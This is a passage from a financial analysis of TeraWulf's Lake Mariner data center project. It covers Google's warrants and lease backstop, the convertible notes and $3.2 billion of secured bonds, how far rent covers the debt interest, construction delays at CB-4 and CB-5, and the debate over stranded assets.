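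The losses reflect a real cost to shareholders, who will have to share a more valuable company with Google. But they don't indicate whether TeraWulf can pay its bills, because it will settle the warrants by issuing shares. Its balance sheet of June 30, 2026, shows $7.9 billion of liabilities, including the $1.8 billion of warrants, and only $148 million of equity. If TeraWulf could count the warrants as equity, its equity would be close to $2 billion.

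### Whether Google has exercised

Google had not exercised any of the warrants by June 30, 2026. The warrant liability was $844.7 million at the start of the year, and adding the reported six-month increase in value of $972.0 million gives exactly the $1,816.7 million on the June balance sheet. An exercise would have removed some warrants from the liability. TeraWulf did receive $7.0 million from warrant exercises in those months, but at the Google warrants' exercise price of one cent a share, that would have meant issuing about 700 million new shares, more than the company had in total. The money must have come from older warrants with higher exercise prices.

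The CB-3 lease started on July 13, 2026, according to Griffin, and Google has been able to exercise the warrant for that building since then. In their reports on the third-quarter results, neither Griffin nor EconoTimes mentions Google exercising any warrants. Google has little reason to hurry, since it can wait until 2030 without the exercise price going up.

TeraWulf has not published how many shares the CB-3 warrant covers. If the first 41 million shares are divided in proportion to the buildings' capacity, CB-3 accounts for about 8.4 million. If they are divided in proportion to the guarantee, of which $600 million took effect with CB-3, CB-3 accounts for about 13.7 million. Based on the June 2026 share count, the warrant would cover between 1.7% and 2.7% of TeraWulf.

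US law generally requires an investor to file a public report once it owns more than 5% of a listed company, counting any shares it has the right to acquire within 60 days. Google's parent company, Alphabet, does not appear to have filed one for TeraWulf, and the CB-3 warrant alone would not require it. Adding the CB-4 warrant would bring the total to 7.6% of the company, which Google would normally have to report even if it did not exercise either warrant.

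In early November 2026, TeraWulf expected rent on the first two of CB-4's four data halls to start shortly and planned to bring the other two online by the end of the year. It expected to finish CB-5 by the end of March 2027. If Google then decided to buy all the shares covered by its warrants at once, it might first have to notify the US antitrust authorities. The warrant form would extend the exercise period past August 2030 if Google were still waiting for clearance.

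## Borrowing, construction and first deliveries, from August 2025 to late 2026

TeraWulf signed the Fluidstack leases before it had the money to build the data centers. It raised most of that money within about ten weeks, selling convertible notes in August 2025 and secured bonds in October.

### The convertible notes

*TeraWulf Completes $850 Million Convertible Notes Offering* (2025), by TeraWulf's law firm, Paul, Weiss, describes the first sale of $850 million in notes, which are due in 2031 and pay 1.00% interest. The total later reached $1 billion. The interest rate is low because holders may exchange the notes for shares at about $12.40 each ($1 billion ÷ 80.5 million shares). TeraWulf pays $10 million a year in interest on this debt. It would pay $77.5 million at the 7.75% rate on its bonds.

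TeraWulf spent $85.5 million, about a tenth of the initial $850 million, on capped calls. These are options a company buys from banks to offset some of the dilution when noteholders convert, up to a set share price. The rest of the money was for the data centers and general corporate purposes.

### The secured bonds and their collateral

WULF Compute, the subsidiary above Akela, borrowed much more. On October 16, 2025, it priced $3.2 billion of 7.75% secured notes due in 2030, and the sale closed a week later. The notes supplied about 74% of the project's funding and TeraWulf put in the other 26% as equity, according to its finance chief, Patrick Fleury, in August 2026 (AllMind's *Q2 2026 TeraWulf Inc Earnings Call* (2026)). That implies about $1.1 billion of equity, close to what the convertible notes raised, so TeraWulf had probably borrowed much of that equity.

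TeraWulf (2025) listed the collateral that bondholders could claim if WULF Compute defaulted:

- nearly all the assets of WULF Compute and of three subsidiaries that guarantee the bonds, including Akela
- the parent's ownership of WULF Compute
- a designated lockbox account belonging to Fluidstack
- until construction is complete, Google's warrants to buy TeraWulf shares

The first two items would let bondholders take over the whole business, including its buildings and leases. The lockbox is more unusual because it belongs to the tenant, Fluidstack. It is a bank account that pays out money in an agreed order, usually with lenders near the front. If Fluidstack's own customers pay into it, bondholders could reach the money before Fluidstack's other creditors, which would matter most in a bankruptcy.

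Google's backstop for each building starts only when the building is complete, so bondholders were lending against CB-5 for an expected 17 months without it. To cover part of this gap, Google pledged its warrants, which bondholders can claim during construction. The warrants were worth about $840 million at the end of September 2025, or 26% of the bonds' face value. They are also a claim on the parent company, whose other projects might keep some value if Lake Mariner stalled.

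The pledge is still much weaker than a guarantee, because Google would lose its fee if construction failed but would not have to pay anything. The pledge lasts until the whole expansion is complete, so the CB-3 warrant is probably still pledged even though its exercise period has begun. That may be another reason for Google to wait before exercising it.

TeraWulf's 2026 share sale made it better able to keep its promise to fund completion. At the end of June 2026, WULF Compute had about $1.5 billion available for $1.7 billion of remaining construction. TeraWulf, its parent, had about $1.45 billion of unrestricted cash in July, far more than the $200 million shortfall. TeraWulf also had to pay for new sites in Kentucky and Maryland, but Fleury said it could fund its plans without selling more shares.

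Moody's rated WULF Compute Ba2 and Fitch rated the bonds BB, both two steps below investment grade. In *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*, Moody's cites the long leases and Google's backstop as stabilizing. It also points to mandatory principal repayments, a reserve account for debt payments and limits on further borrowing. The risks it considers are construction, dependence on a few tenants and experience in the sector.

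### Whether the rent covers the debt

Interest on the bonds is $248 million a year (7.75% of $3.2 billion), which was more than TeraWulf's annual revenue when WULF Compute sold them. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025) put revenue at about $140 million for 2024 and $82 million for the first half of 2025.

WULF Compute therefore had to set money aside to pay interest during construction. It made the first half-yearly payment in April 2026. At the end of June, it still had about $400 million in its reserve and construction-interest accounts, enough for about 19 months of interest.

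Quartr's *TeraWulf (WULF) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives the expected annual rent from the three Fluidstack buildings as about $670 million and their NOI as $565 million. That is 2.3 times the interest. But these figures are ten-year averages, and the rent starts lower. If it rises 3% a year, as the totals suggest, the cover in the first full year looks like this:

| | Annual rent | NOI | NOI ÷ bond interest |
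| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year average | $670 million | $565 million | 2.3 |
| First year, same margin | $584 million | $492 million | 2.0 |
| First year, 80% margin | $584 million | $467 million | 1.9 |

Core42's rent adds to this. Griffin reports that TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, expects leasing revenue to reach an annual rate of about $700 million by the end of March 2027. This is close to the sum of the estimated starting rents for Fluidstack and Core42, which supports the 3% estimate. At a margin of 80% to 85%, that revenue would produce $560 million to $595 million of NOI, or about 2.3 to 2.4 times the interest.

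WULF Compute must repay principal as well. If it earned $580 million a year from April 2027 and used everything left after interest to repay the bonds, it would still owe about $2 billion when they mature in October 2030. It will almost certainly have to refinance, at a cost that will depend on Fluidstack's condition and interest rates at the time.

New lenders would have some protection. All three Fluidstack leases would have about six years and more than $4 billion of rent remaining, and Google could not pay to exit a well-filled building until at least 2032. But Google's backstop would have shrunk by then, and a new loan would have to be repaid largely from rent in the later years of the leases.

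### CB-3 opens and the first $600 million takes effect

TeraWulf delivers the buildings one data hall at a time, a data hall being a large room of computers. Nazar Khan, the technology chief, described the last steps on the August 2026 call:

1. Workers check that the power and cooling equipment is correctly installed.
2. They switch on each system, and the tenant begins moving in racks of servers.
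3. They test how the systems perform. Once the hall passes, TeraWulf has met its contractual delivery milestone and rent begins.

CB-3's first hall was ready in late June 2026 and its second in mid-July. TeraWulf had promised the building for the first half of the year, so it was about two weeks late.

The completion of CB-3 put $600 million of Google's backstop into effect. That is a third of the $1.8 billion for CB-3 and CB-4, although CB-3 has only about a fifth of the two buildings' combined capacity. At roughly $9 million per MW, CB-3 cost about $380 million to build, less than the amount Google is backing. The remaining $2.6 billion of the backstop depends on CB-4 and CB-5.

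Fluidstack began paying rent on the first hall before the building was complete. If the same happens at CB-4, Fluidstack will pay rent on some halls there for weeks before Google's backstop covers them.

### Delays at CB-4 and CB-5

In February 2026, TeraWulf (2026) said its progress matched its tenants' deployment timelines. In early July, it agreed on new delivery dates with Fluidstack for each data hall.

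| Building | Promised in August 2025 | Plan in August 2026 | Status in early November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB-3 | First half of 2026 | Complete | Earning rent |
| CB-4 | End of 2026 | Rent from the first hall in late September | Machines switched on in two of four halls, rent expected shortly; other two halls due by year-end |
| CB-5 | Second half of 2026 | Power to the first hall in very early January 2027 | Completion due by the end of March 2027 |

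CB-4's first hall has therefore missed the revised date too, by at least a month. The whole building could still meet the original deadline, but only if TeraWulf delivers all four halls in the last two months of the year. CB-5 will be about three months late even if nothing else goes wrong. This delay postpones about $79 million of rent, at the building's average rate, while interest on the bonds for the same three months is $62 million.

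Khan gave two reasons for the new schedule. Electricians were scarce across the industry, so TeraWulf hired a second electrical contractor and planned for about 1,000 electricians at the peak. Fluidstack was also changing its power, cooling and operating requirements during construction to suit the latest computers.

The lease amendments fit this account. Fluidstack agreed to pay more rent, which it probably would not have done if it blamed only its landlord for the delays. If the extra $300 million arrives in equal annual amounts over ten years, TeraWulf earns about 15% a year on its $150 million contribution to the fit-out, well above the 7.75% interest on the bonds. The new dates also reduced the risk that Fluidstack could use the delays to end a lease.

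The fit-out payments and the extra capacity in CB-4 and CB-5 together add more than $500 million in rent and bring Fluidstack's contracted total to about $7.2 billion.

### The cost of construction

TeraWulf expected the project to cost about $8.6 million per MW when it sold the bonds. By August 2026 the estimate was $9.1 million, and in November Fleury lowered it to $8.9 million. All three estimates are within the original range of $8 million to $10 million.

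The average of $8.9 million per MW slightly understates the cost of the Fluidstack buildings because it includes Core42's cheaper space. WULF Compute had spent about $2.9 billion by the end of September and had about $1 billion left to spend. Dividing the $3.9 billion total by the average gives 438 MW, the capacity of the three Fluidstack buildings plus Core42's 60 MW. Without Core42's space, which cost about $430 million, the Fluidstack buildings come to roughly $3.5 billion, or $9.2 million per MW.

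The amount of the bonds was fixed in 2025, so TeraWulf has to cover the increase. Fleury expected equity to rise from 26% of the project's funding to 32%. With $3.2 billion of bonds, that means about $380 million more from TeraWulf, apparently including its contribution to the fit-out. The extra equity makes the bonds safer, because TeraWulf's shareholders would absorb more losses before bondholders lost anything.

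### Revenue so far and who uses the computers

TeraWulf earned $63 million in revenue from data center leases in the third quarter of 2026, up from $31.9 million in the second quarter and $7.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, when leasing was just starting (*TeraWulf, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*). This was the first quarter in which leasing revenue, before operating costs, was about equal to the quarter's interest on the bonds.

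Griffin's account of the November call does not separate Fluidstack's rent from Core42's. At their average rates, CB-3 would have earned about $18 million in the quarter and Core42's space about $27 million, which leaves about $18 million of the $63 million unexplained. Some of it may be fit-out work that TeraWulf charged to its tenants, which contributed $2.8 million in the second quarter. If so, multiplying the $63 million by four would not give the annual rent.

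Neither TeraWulf nor Fluidstack appears to have named the companies that use Fluidstack's computers at Lake Mariner. Anthropic is plausibly one of them. In August 2026, Prager said the new lease in Kentucky "expands our relationship with Anthropic", which suggests Anthropic was already using a TeraWulf site. But he may have meant TeraWulf's other data center project with Fluidstack, in Abernathy, Texas.

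Google's involvement goes beyond the guarantee, as Prager said TeraWulf was working with both Fluidstack and Google to have the buildings ready when the hardware arrived. His statement and the contract clauses about Google's equipment make it more likely that some of the machines are Google's, but they do not show who will run AI models on them.

### The worry about stranded data centers

In October 2026, some analysts described TeraWulf's unfinished data centers as stranded assets, meaning property that may never earn back its cost. Prager replied that most critics had the order of construction backwards (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears*). TeraWulf's shares rose 7% on October 26.

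In August, Prager had said the company's approach was to control the site and its power, sign a tenant, borrow against the lease and then deliver in phases. If he meant the steps to happen in that order, the approach is a good answer to the charge that TeraWulf is building without customers. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack signed for all three buildings before WULF Compute sold its bonds. By early November, Fluidstack's machines were running in half of CB-4.

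It does less to address worries about the debt. In October, CB-4 and CB-5, which account for 89% of Fluidstack's capacity, were still earning no rent and had no backstop from Google. If Fluidstack had failed that month, TeraWulf would have had two nearly finished buildings designed for Fluidstack and no tenant for them. Given the demand for space, it could probably have found another tenant, but perhaps at a lower rent or after expensive changes. This risk falls as each building opens, and most of it should be gone by the end of March 2027 if TeraWulf keeps to its schedule, though the company will still need to refinance in 2030.

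TeraWulf takes more risk at its newer sites, where it buys land and arranges power before it has a tenant. It paid $200 million for its site in Hawesville, Kentucky, and leased it to Anthropic less than six months later. Its Muskie site, also in Kentucky, had no tenant in August 2026, although TeraWulf had already posted credit with the local utility for power lines and electricity. An unused site would cost much less than an unused data center, so "stranded" describes these sites only loosely.

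Government rules could also limit what TeraWulf builds next. In 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order on data center development. Prager said the order would not delay Lake Mariner, where WULF Compute's buildings already had their permits, and that he expected stricter rules for large power users in every major market.

### Google's support for other TeraWulf leases

Google has since supported two more projects. In 2025 it provided $1.3 billion of credit support for Abernathy, TeraWulf's 168 MW joint venture with Fluidstack. TeraWulf agreed in July 2026 to sell its 50.1% share for about $530 million. By November 2026, Google had agreed to support Anthropic's 20-year lease of 401 MW in Kentucky, worth about $19 billion. If Anthropic defaults after the lease starts, Google must either take over the lease or make a payment that reduces the project's debt. Google's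 support ends if Anthropic obtains specified investment-grade ratings. Google does not appear to have received new TeraWulf warrants for either project.
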